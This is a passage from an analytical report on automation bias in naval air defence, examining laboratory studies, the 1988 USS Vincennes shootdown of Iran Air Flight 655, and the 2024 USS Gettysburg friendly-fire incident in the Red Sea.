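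The evidence that shorter deadlines reduce accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase agreement with wrong advice. Such agreement increases in some tasks, but the direction and size of the effect depend on the aid's reliability and on when people see the advice. Even where agreement with wrong advice increases, a good aid may still reduce the total number of errors. The remaining errors will be concentrated in cases where the aid is wrong, which a hurried crew is least likely to notice.

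### When people ignore a good aid

People learn to disregard alarms that are usually false. In an experiment with 122 airport security screeners, one version of an explosives detector had a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and only 30 percent of its alarms were true. The screeners ignored about half of its true alarms on difficult targets. If a ship's crew did the same with a classifier that flags 98 percent of attackers, the crew would respond to only about 49 percent of the attackers. An operator on USS Stark reportedly switched off the audible missile alarm because of its false alarms, which meant he could no longer hear the true ones either.

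Some of this distrust is reasonable, because an alarm that is right three times in ten may be too unreliable to justify firing. But operators make a mistake when they let past false alarms also stop them from making a radio call or taking a second look, which require far less certainty.

Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing an automated aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more strongly than experiencing its successes. This should make operators of unreliable equipment cautious, but in 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg relied on equipment with known faults. People may lose trust in a whole system after one bad failure, or get used to minor faults and keep using it.

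False alarms make people less willing to act when an aid alerts them, while missed targets make them less willing to relax when it is silent. A crew can therefore be sceptical of every alarm and still assume that the sky is empty when the system is silent.

It therefore matters whether people know how good the aid is in each situation. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants decide whether to fire in a simulated combat task, with an aid that, like IFF, could confirm a friend but not an enemy. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their decisions to it more appropriately than those who had to work it out. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable did not necessarily rely on it more.

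Experts also disagree about which error an accident illustrates. Kahn and colleagues classify the Vincennes shooting as a case of rejecting a correct machine output, while others have treated it as automation bias.

### From simulated consoles to trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were not sailors, and some had been learning the task for only a few minutes. But results from pilots and airport screeners show that professional training does not remove the errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Training may still reduce the bias, as the cadets' results suggest, though cadets are not yet officers, and identifying aircraft by their wings is a small part of an air-defence team's work.

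Experiments with serving personnel are mostly small. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve American military police soldiers fired live ammunition at targets that represented friends or enemies. They wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees and carried rifles with an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. Live fire is more realistic than pictures on a screen, but nobody was shooting at the soldiers, and a sample of twelve is too small to reveal much about rare errors.

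Crews at sea are probably more likely to stop checking an automated aid than participants in laboratory experiments are. An experimenter with an hour per participant needs the aid to fail often, so failure rates of 12, 20 or even 50 percent are common. A crew may work with its equipment for months without noticing a serious failure, and people stop checking when an aid is consistently accurate. Crews also stand long watches, and in a study of 22 operators of unmanned aircraft, fatigue appeared to alter the effect of trust in an automated target identification system. Results from rested volunteers may therefore not hold at the end of a night watch.

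Laboratory studies may overstate how readily operators accept wrong machine judgments, because a student loses nothing by accepting a wrong label and people can be more careful when mistakes have consequences. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants who stood to lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the AI's advice, though their overall performance hardly changed. A crew deciding whether to fire has a much stronger reason to slow down but often doesn't have time.

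Participants in the luggage and aircraft experiments had between 4.5 and 10 seconds to judge a single image, which is comparable to the time a crew has against a fast sea-skimming missile. But a ship's crew watching an aircraft approach from an airfield may have several minutes, during which new readings arrive and people discuss them. That crew has time to check, so errors are more likely to come from discounting evidence, failing to take it in, or trusting that a colleague has looked. Experiments in which one person judges single images provide little evidence about how such errors build up in a team.

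## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner?

On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 seven minutes and five seconds after detecting it. The flight was a regular Sunday service from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, to Dubai. The ship's Aegis system tracked the Airbus accurately throughout, but the captain, William Rogers, fired because he believed it was an F-14 fighter diving towards his ship. The US Department of Defense inquiry could compare the crew's memories with the sensor record because the ship's computers had taped the radar data, the IFF replies and most operators' button presses. Times in this section are Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iran's.

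### A gunfight under an air route

At about 06:15, Iranian gunboats fired near the ship's helicopter as it watched them. Rogers headed for the boats at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. When two boats turned towards the American ships, he asked for and got permission to fire, and the shooting began at 06:43. The airliner took off four minutes later. At 06:50, a round jammed in the forward gun. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information center.

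The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Military and civilian aircraft shared the Bandar Abbas airfield. Iranian fighters had taken off from there on 18 April during a battle with American ships, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 there on 25 June. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and an Iranian patrol aircraft about 60 miles to the west was in a good position to direct one.

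The airliner's late departure made it easier to mistake for a fighter. It should have left at 06:20 but took off at 06:47. F-14s had flown a patrol from the airfield every day for eight days, and three of the last four patrols had begun at about 07:00. The takeoff was therefore closer to the fighters' recent start time than to the airliner's scheduled departure. But Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave Bandar Abbas before 09:10, so if the Vincennes crew had noticed that it had not yet left, they would have had a strong reason to expect it.

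Recent experience could also mislead the crew. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Only two of those challenges were to airliners, and 125 were to Iranian military aircraft. But crews did not challenge aircraft at random, so these figures are a poor guide to the traffic as a whole. About 1,775 airline flights passed through the neighbouring Omani control area in a single week that July.

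### Minute by minute

The table sets the ship's recorded data beside the crew's reports and later testimony. Distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

| Time | Recorded data on the airliner | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, civil code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor has looked at the airline timetable and found no match |
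| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | An operator sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civil code only | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Rogers's air-warfare adviser reports an F-14 to the admiral in command; another officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 25 miles, 8,400 feet | One operator later remembers 12,000 feet at this range, followed by a descent |
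| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Near the end of this minute, by the inquiry's estimate, Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Between 12 and 11 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves; operators later remember heights between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

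Rogers knew of a possible threat for only part of this time, about three minutes and forty seconds by Fogarty's estimate. For most of that period, he was also directing the fight with the boats. General Crist, the regional commander, thought Rogers had less than a minute to make the actual decision.

### How the crew identified an F-14

The label "unknown assumed enemy" was routine for any track from Iran. The more specific mistake came from IFF (identification friend or foe). The identification supervisor had a separate console that displayed IFF replies only from a chosen band of ranges, known as the range gate. When he selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, he set the gate over the airfield. He had to move the gate by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it in place for almost 90 seconds.

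The airliner flew several miles towards the ship while the console was still displaying replies from the airfield. The console showed a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airfield was normally below the ship's horizon, but humid air was carrying signals beyond the horizon that morning.

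Nobody has established which aircraft sent the Mode 2 code, but there is good evidence that the airliner did not. The main combat system, which attaches each reply to a track, recorded only the civil code 6760 from the airliner throughout the flight. Airbus said it had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2 equipment.

The supervisor saw the military code once and announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal headset circuit. The tactical information coordinator then queried the aircraft again and received only a civil code, but he did not change his mind. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens, where everyone who looked afterwards saw the tag but not that it was based on a single reading.

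Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14, but the operator there denied making such a report. Fogarty believed the room had probably raised the first alarm, while Crist traced the identification to the IFF reading. If Crist was right, some of the crew believed they had two independent sources when they had only one.

The crew had two chances to correct the mistake. The first was when they checked the airline timetable but failed to find Flight 655. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, attributes this partly to darkness in the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The second was when an officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR". Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else challenged the F-14 identification.

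### Nine radio warnings

The inquiry's timeline lists five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, while Cox counts seven and three. Airliners do not normally listen to the military frequency, so silence on that frequency did not show whether the aircraft was an airliner.

The warnings from Vincennes on the civil frequency gave a course and speed and addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Only the fourth warning, sent by the frigate USS Sides less than a minute before Rogers turned the key, appears to have included the transponder code 6760, which the pilot could have recognised as his own.

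Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the civil distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the failure to monitor it "significantly negligent", since the United States had asked all aircraft in the Gulf to do so. Either explanation, or both, could account for the pilot's silence.

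The crew could not easily reach the pilot through air traffic control either. American ships in the Gulf each had one suitable radio, which crews kept on the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take an hour. Even a pilot who heard a warning might have hesitated to obey it. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot had turned as USS Halyburton instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

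### Reports of a descent

The ship's radar and the height signals from the airliner's own transponder both show that it climbed from takeoff until the missiles hit it. According to Crist, the reports that it was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who repeated them over the headset circuit at every opportunity and was shouting by the end. His console would have shown the height increasing.

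Captain Rogers also heard the reports from his most trusted air-defence officer, whom he had put beside him as an adviser and who passed them on as fact. The officer could have checked them on the console in front of him, but he later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted his colleagues over a machine that was right, so this was not the usual form of automation bias.

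Crowe wrote that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of decreasing altitude and the decision to fire. That fits Fogarty's finding that the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 06:53:45, 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. The interval is an estimate because the timing of these reports depends on memory. The inquiry's list of recorded voice circuits does not include the internal ones that carried them.

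Witnesses remembered the timing differently. The coordinator testified that he reported a descent when the airliner was 11 miles away, possibly again at 10, and again at 9. The recorded track shows the airliner reaching 11 miles about five seconds after Rogers turned the key, so if the coordinator was right, none of those reports could have influenced the decision. Other operators remembered a descent beginning at 20 miles or more, over a minute before the decision.

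Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers himself. This fits the coordinator's memory of giving reports once a mile after 11 miles, and Crist's account that the coordinator described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. If someone hears "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet, an approaching aircraft seems to be losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The theory does not explain why he failed to notice the true altitude, or why others remembered the aircraft descending when it was much farther away.

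### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, why the crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes. From their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, so on this theory he perceived the data in a way that fitted an attack. The US Department of Defense inquiry calls this "scenario fulfillment".

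The errors do form a pattern. Witnesses tended to remember the airliner as too high when it was far away and too low when it was close:

| Range | Recorded height | Height one operator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The first and last rows come from the same operator, and each of the others comes from a different one. Together, the rows show a climb as a dive, which random misreadings would be unlikely to do.

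However, these recollections come from hearings held 10 to 16 days later, and some of the distortion may have occurred after the shot. Several people remembered a height of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height about 33 seconds after the missile hit, while falling into the sea. Operators who saw that number on their screens may later have remembered it as the height at launch. The ship's report that day also gave 7,800 feet, which could have reinforced the mistake.

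The record of button presses is better evidence that the team was struggling, because it does not depend on memory. In the last two minutes, the missile system supervisor asked more than twenty times for permission to point a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. The anti-air warfare coordinator had to authorise this but did not complete the sequence. He repeatedly pressed "engage" when the system required him to select a weapon, and pressed the right button only after Rogers had turned the key. It is unclear from the record how much of this was due to stress and how much to inexperience. Crist described the coordinator as inexperienced and qualified only through on-the-job training.

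"Scenario fulfillment" is also hard to disprove, since almost any error that made the airliner seem to be attacking would count as evidence for it. It describes how people can keep a wrong belief despite contrary data, but not where each false number came from.

### Was it the wrong track number?

A rival explanation starts with the number 4474, which belonged to two different aircraft within a few minutes. The inquiry's timeline gives the sequence:

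1. At 06:47, Vincennes reported the airliner to other ships over the data link as track 4474.
2. At 06:48, USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer on Vincennes recognised the duplicate, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474.
3. At 06:51, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.
4. At 06:52, an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. It was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Forty seconds later, the number disappeared from the system.

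In Cox's account, Rogers asked about track 4474, and someone in the combat information center answered that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but the aircraft was an American jet on its way down to an aircraft carrier.

In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, her thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) had earlier examined the question by statistically comparing the taped data with the witnesses' recollections. She also interviewed Rogers, who believed there had been such a mix-up. She concluded that the data supported him, that the main problem was a failure to distinguish two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. In *The Vicennes incident*, she and her supervisor, Nancy Roberts, later presented swapped track numbers more cautiously, as one possible explanation for the reported descent.

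The best evidence for this explanation is the speed several of the crew remembered, 445 to 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit, but the second aircraft labeled 4474 was flying at 448. Expecting an F-14 might lead someone to remember a higher speed, but it would not explain such a close match.

The timing is a problem for the theory. The operator selected 4474 during the minute that began at 06:52, so the number must have disappeared by about 06:53:45. According to Fogarty, the heights reaching Rogers first became wrong at that time. An earlier query could have suggested a descent, but the coordinator could not have kept reading new heights from a track that no longer existed. Correct data were also still in use at about 06:54, when another operator broadcast a warning that gave the airliner's speed as 385 knots.

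Fogarty rejected the idea of a track-number problem because no two aircraft had held the same number on the data link at the same time. That rules out one kind of computer error, but someone could still have asked about an old number after the computer had reassigned it to another aircraft. The tapes cannot show whether Rogers did this, because analysts could not recover the button presses at the consoles of the captain, his adviser and the tactical action officer.

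Dotterway's statistics cannot settle the question either, because half of her comparison consists of the same unreliable memories. She also used the unclassified version of the inquiry, which omitted the entry about HMS Manchester. The mix-up may well explain the false speed and perhaps one report of a descent, but it does not explain the coordinator's repeated reports well. A confusion of range and height, reinforced by expectation, explains those better. The two explanations are compatible, because a busy officer is more likely to use an old number, and someone who already expects an attack is less likely to question the answer.

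### The displays and the watch team

Poor displays made the errors harder to catch. The large screens Rogers watched did not show height, and the range gate that produced the false IFF reading gave no help to an operator who forgot to move it. Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes. But the coordinator and the adviser had consoles that could show the true height, so the displays alone do not explain why they reported a descent.

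The way Rogers had organised his team removed a further check. Before entering the Gulf, he had moved responsibility for the air picture from the anti-air warfare coordinator to his adviser, who also had to report to the admiral by radio. In Fogarty's view, that left the anti-air warfare coordinator "acting largely as a console operator". The tactical information coordinator thought him weak and took on a leading role himself, so the man most convinced of the attack was supplying the adviser with information. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who stood between them in the chain, was too inexperienced to question it.

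Rear Admiral Anthony Less could not independently check the threat because the data link was not working aboard his flagship in Bahrain. He relied on radio reports from Vincennes that an F-14 was approaching and had ignored a warning. He agreed that Rogers could fire but told him to warn the aircraft first.

### Rogers's conduct

Some naval officers blamed Rogers for being there. According to Cox, his ship had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because he handled it aggressively, and he had repeatedly asked Less for a more active role. That morning he left his assigned station for the Strait of Hormuz, and a superior ordered him back. He turned towards the strait again when his helicopter came under fire, and crossed into Iranian waters chasing the boats. Less did not know this when he approved the attack on them. Crowe told reporters that the ship had been in international waters,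 but later admitted that this was wrong.

Cox thinks the boats probably fired at the helicopter as a warning and notes that they were not attacking merchant ships at the time. The US Department of Defense inquiry treats the shots as a hostile act. After such an act, the rules of engagement allowed pursuit into Iranian waters if the boats remained an imminent threat. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied those rules correctly.

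If the critics are right, Rogers's decisions explain why Vincennes was fighting beneath an air route and why an aircraft from Bandar Abbas seemed to be part of the battle, but they do not explain the false IFF reading or the reported descent. Rogers was also more cautious with the aircraft than this reputation suggests. He had told Less that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held fire at that distance because the crew had detected no fighter radar, and waited until the aircraft was less than 12 miles away.

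### What the crew of USS Sides concluded

USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, with a less capable radar. Her captain, Commander David Carlson, heard the contact reported as an F-14. According to Cox, he had his crew call it by radio and aim a missile-guidance radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react. The aircraft did not react, and it was climbing gradually and sending out no fighter radar signals, so Carlson decided that it was an airliner. He did not tell Rogers, because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture.

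The inquiry's version is less clear-cut. It records that Carlson judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because it would pass well clear of his ship and because F-14s had a limited ability to attack ships. Those reasons would apply to an F-14 as well as to an airliner. But two crew members testified that they had identified a civil flight and told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

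The comparison shows that a crew with simpler equipment could get the correct height and civil code, but not that Carlson would have done better in Rogers's place. Carlson's ship was not in a gunfight, the aircraft was not flying straight towards it, and nobody aboard had reported a military code from their own equipment.

Carlson stayed silent because he misjudged how the Vincennes crew was using Aegis. Vincennes did have the better picture through Aegis, but a crew member had identified the aircraft as an F-14 after misreading a separate console. Carlson had about three minutes to give a warning, which might have prompted the crew to check the altitude again. It might also have had no effect, since Rogers had already heard "possible COMAIR" from one of his own officers.

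### Would correct information have changed the decision?

Crowe accepted that the crew had made errors but argued that they did not determine the outcome. Without the F-14 identification, he wrote, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The lack of a military code would have meant little, because Iranian fighters had flown without any IFF code on 18 April. Flying inside an airway was weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian, since an attacker might use one as cover. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have come down to attack. Whatever the crew reported, the aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, was flying straight towards the ship and did not answer.

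Crowe is right that no single correction would have proved the aircraft harmless. But he considers the errors mostly one at a time, and Rogers heard them together. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the reports made him 98 percent sure of an attack, with the military code multiplying the odds by four and the descent by three. In the earlier example of a choice between an attacker and an airliner, the threshold for firing was about 91 percent.

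| Information Rogers receives | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| Everything he was told | 98% |
| No military code | 92% |
| No report of a descent | 94% |
| Neither | 80% |
| No military code, and a correct report of a steady climb | 45% |

The last row assumes that a steady climb is one-fifth as likely for an attacker as for an airliner. Removing either error alone leaves the probability above the threshold, as it must for Crowe's argument to hold. Removing both errors, or replacing the false descent with the true climb, takes it below the threshold. Crowe also treats a missing military code as equivalent to a false one, although a missing code may prove little and the reported F-14 code was strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

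Rogers's behaviour suggests individual facts mattered to him. He let the aircraft pass his 20-mile limit because one expected sign of a fighter was missing. Hearing that it had only a civil code and was climbing like an airliner could have given him reason to wait again, though not for long. He believed his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and an aircraft armed with Mavericks might already have been close enough to fire them.

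Senior officers disagreed about whether the final report of a rapid descent influenced the decision to fire. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal", but Crowe pointed out that the coordinator's last report came after the order to fire. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data, but also found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Fogarty's findings are consistent, because the first concerns what might have prevented the deaths and the second concerns whether Rogers was to blame.

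### Consequences

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. Crist rejected that recommendation, but his reasons are blacked out in the released copy. Crowe, who reviewed the case next, found no culpable conduct aboard the ship. Cox reports that the Navy disciplined nobody and awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. A year before the shootdown, the captain of USS Stark had lost his career after failing to fire.

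Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility, because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner take off towards it. According to Cox, Iranians still believe that the Americans shot the airliner down deliberately. The inquiry found no evidence of that, and the crew first reported destroying an F-14.

Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled it in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. It did not accept legal liability. Because the settlement ended the case, the court never ruled on whether the attack was lawful.

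## Why did warships fire on friendly aircraft in the Red Sea in 2024?

In 2024, two warships in the Red Sea fired on friendly aircraft when they lacked much of the evidence that would have identified the aircraft. On USS Vincennes, by contrast, the combat system recorded the airliner's height and civil code correctly, but the crew reported different information to their captain. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone, and both missed. In December, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters returning to their aircraft carrier, destroying one. Nobody died in either incident.

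More is public about the Gettysburg incident. The US Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, along with three others from the same deployment, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes it in one paragraph. The Navy blacked out much of the report, and most of the published detail comes from journalists who quoted the unredacted parts. Air Force Times says the report is 152 pages long. RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* (2025) describes a 600-page report released on Thursday 5 December, but 5 December was a Friday, and the higher page count may cover all four investigations.

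### Two missiles in about a minute

The cruiser Gettysburg was one of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's escorts. On the evening of 21 December 2024, Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. According to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reported in the air.

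Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time on 21 December. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea, so accounts give both dates. The first target was an F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter carrying fuel for other jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the tanker's pilot was approaching the carrier to land when he saw a missile rise from Gettysburg. He assumed that the cruiser was shooting at a drone or a Houthi missile until the missile turned towards him. He and his weapon systems officer ejected just before it hit, and rescuers later pulled both from the water.

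Another Super Hornet, which had recently refuelled from the tanker, was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot turned on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

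US Central Command initially said the destroyed jet had just taken off from the carrier (Fortune, 2024), but the investigation found that it was returning. The difference matters because a jet coming in to land flies toward the ships, as a missile does.

### A plan the cruiser's crew did not know

Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence, so its crew needed to know where every friendly aircraft was supposed to be. But they had rarely worked with the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the other ships to two days. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, and rejoined it in the Red Sea on 18 December. Truman had arrived on 14 December, seven days before the shooting,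 according to TWZ and the dates given by Air Force Times, although Air Force Times also says that it arrived ten days before.

Nobody from the cruiser Gettysburg took part in planning the strikes on Yemen. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing for that night, but the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit. Members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return, or how the Houthis might respond.

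The plan changed when the Houthis fired early and the group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Even an officer who had memorised the original plan would no longer have known which jets were in the air or when they would land.

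### How the identifying evidence disappeared

A carrier's escorts normally have several ways to recognise a returning jet. That night, every one of them was unreliable.

| Source of evidence | What it should provide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft | The ship's equipment was faulty, and the watch team did not know |
| Link 16 | Each jet's report of its own position | It was down for about three hours that evening and had performed badly for weeks |
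| The cruiser's SPY-1 radar | An unbroken track of the jet's flight | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land |
| The carrier's E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | A view from above | Its radar had problems |
| Reports of landings | A count of the jets still in the air | The crew believed that all of them had landed |

The IFF equipment failed in several ways. The investigators listed "stale" IFF video, which presumably means that old replies stayed on the display, and Mode 5 replies that did not appear. The equipment also failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft, so a jet could send a correct reply and its track would still not show one. These faults were intermittent, which may be more dangerous than a complete failure because a console that shows some replies appears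 to be working.

The Link 16 outage is harder to connect with the shots. It lasted from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, so if the times for the outage and the shots are on the same clock, the link was back more than two hours before Gettysburg fired. However, TWZ quotes a finding that the ship suffered "numerous losses" of the link in the preceding days and hours. The investigators also identified a problem with the messages in which aircraft report their own position, so a link can be connected and still not deliver the message that would identify a jet.

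The crew restored full radar coverage only shortly before the shots. A gap in coverage can break a track, and when the radar detects the aircraft again, the computer may start a new track with no identity attached. The aircraft then seems to appear suddenly at close range, as a low-flying missile does when it crosses the horizon. This would help explain the mistake, but the published accounts do not establish that it happened.

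The watch in the combat information center also changed as the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Several other watchstanders told investigators that the equipment failed often, but nobody had properly reported the problems up the chain of command. The Aviationist lists the faults in the IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar but also reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, which is true only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

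### What an absent reply was worth

The lack of an IFF reply is strong evidence that a contact is hostile only if the crew would almost certainly have seen a reply from a friendly aircraft. Suppose that working equipment misses one friendly reply in fifty and that a missile never replies. Seeing no reply then multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile by 50. If faulty equipment misses half of all friendly replies, seeing no reply multiplies those odds by only 2.

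Suppose also that three friendly jets are in the air for every missile, so the odds that a contact is a missile start at 1 to 3. A crew that thinks the jets have landed might start at 20 to 1 instead. The last column of the table shows the probability that the contact is a missile even after a further check identifies it as a jet. As in the earlier example, the check correctly identifies 90 percent of jets but wrongly identifies 5 percent of missiles as jets. All these figures are invented.

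| What the crew believes | Probability of a missile after no IFF reply | Probability after the check indicates a jet |
|---|---|---|
| Jets are in the air and IFF is faulty | 40% | 4% |
| Jets are in the air and IFF works | 94% | 48% |
| All jets have landed and IFF is faulty | 98% | 69% |
| All jets have landed and IFF works | 99.9% | 98% |

The earlier calculation put the threshold for firing on a contact that might be a two-seat jet at about a 6 percent chance that it was hostile. Only the crew with both facts right would lower its estimate below that after the check and hold fire. The others would fire whatever the check showed, so they would see no reason to spend time on it. Counting the loss of a friendly jet as eight deaths would raise the threshold to 21 percent but change none of these decisions.

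A single false belief can therefore make a crew stop looking for evidence. A firm answer from the carrier's controllers would be more reliable than the check in the example and might correct both false beliefs. But someone on the cruiser would have to ask for it, or someone on the carrier would have to volunteer it.

### Who called the jets missiles?

The two jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". According to the investigation, as quoted by The Aviationist, the team in the combat information center "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles". This wording suggests that people made the inference. But Air Force Times reports that someone later saw a friendly symbol on a track that had been misidentified as a cruise missile. Either an operator or one of the combat system's automatic rules could have entered that identification.

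The published accounts do not establish which of them did. The answer may be in the redacted passages, since Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes this report as the most heavily redacted of the four. The accounts also omit the firing mode the crew had selected in Aegis. Fully automatic firing is unlikely, though, because the investigators refer throughout to the captain's "decision to engage".

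This gap limits what one can conclude from the finding that people at several levels relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. If the computer proposed "missile" and the crew agreed, they made an error of commission. If the computer made no wrong recommendation but failed to show a friendly reply, and the crew concluded that no friendly aircraft was there, their mistake was to assume that the system would have shown one. The second possibility better fits a phrase from the report quoted in Air Force Times, "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

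The jets' movements might have exposed the error. A fighter slowing to land normally flies well below 544 knots, the speed of the subsonic missile in the earlier calculations. According to The Washington Times, the report found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The published accounts do not list those data points or give the jets' speeds and altitudes.

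A crew that had just fought off real missiles may also have expected more. According to a Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online, there appeared to be some confusion aboard about whether the attack was over, and fatigue may have contributed.

### Almost five minutes without an order

At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed the friendly symbol on the supposed missile, which gave the group's staff reason to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread, but the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch for the admiral's staff, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes.

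Such an order could have done little for the tanker's crew, because the missile was already on its way. An order within the first few seconds might have stopped the launch against the jet a minute behind them. The investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the shot at this jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). During the rest of the delay, the staff gave no order that protected the third jet or any other aircraft still to land.

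TWZ mentions calls to cease fire that people ignored or did not hear. These calls are compatible with the finding about the battle watch captain, because an appeal over the radio is not an order from the staff. But they suggest that at least some of those who recognised the mistake could not get the cruiser's crew to act on it.

The investigation found that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This finding applies to the group as a whole, since the people bringing the jets in to land knew they were friendly but the people firing the missiles did not. The carrier and the cruiser were also giving aircrews conflicting information. The investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and persisting when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. On Vincennes, the officer who called out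 "possible COMAIR" did not persist.

The part of the finding about time is difficult to test because the published accounts do not give the time between when the cruiser detected the tanker as a separate contact and the first launch. If it was only a few seconds, the chance to prevent the shot came mostly earlier, when someone could have told the new watch about the IFF fault or counted the jets that had landed.

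### Blame

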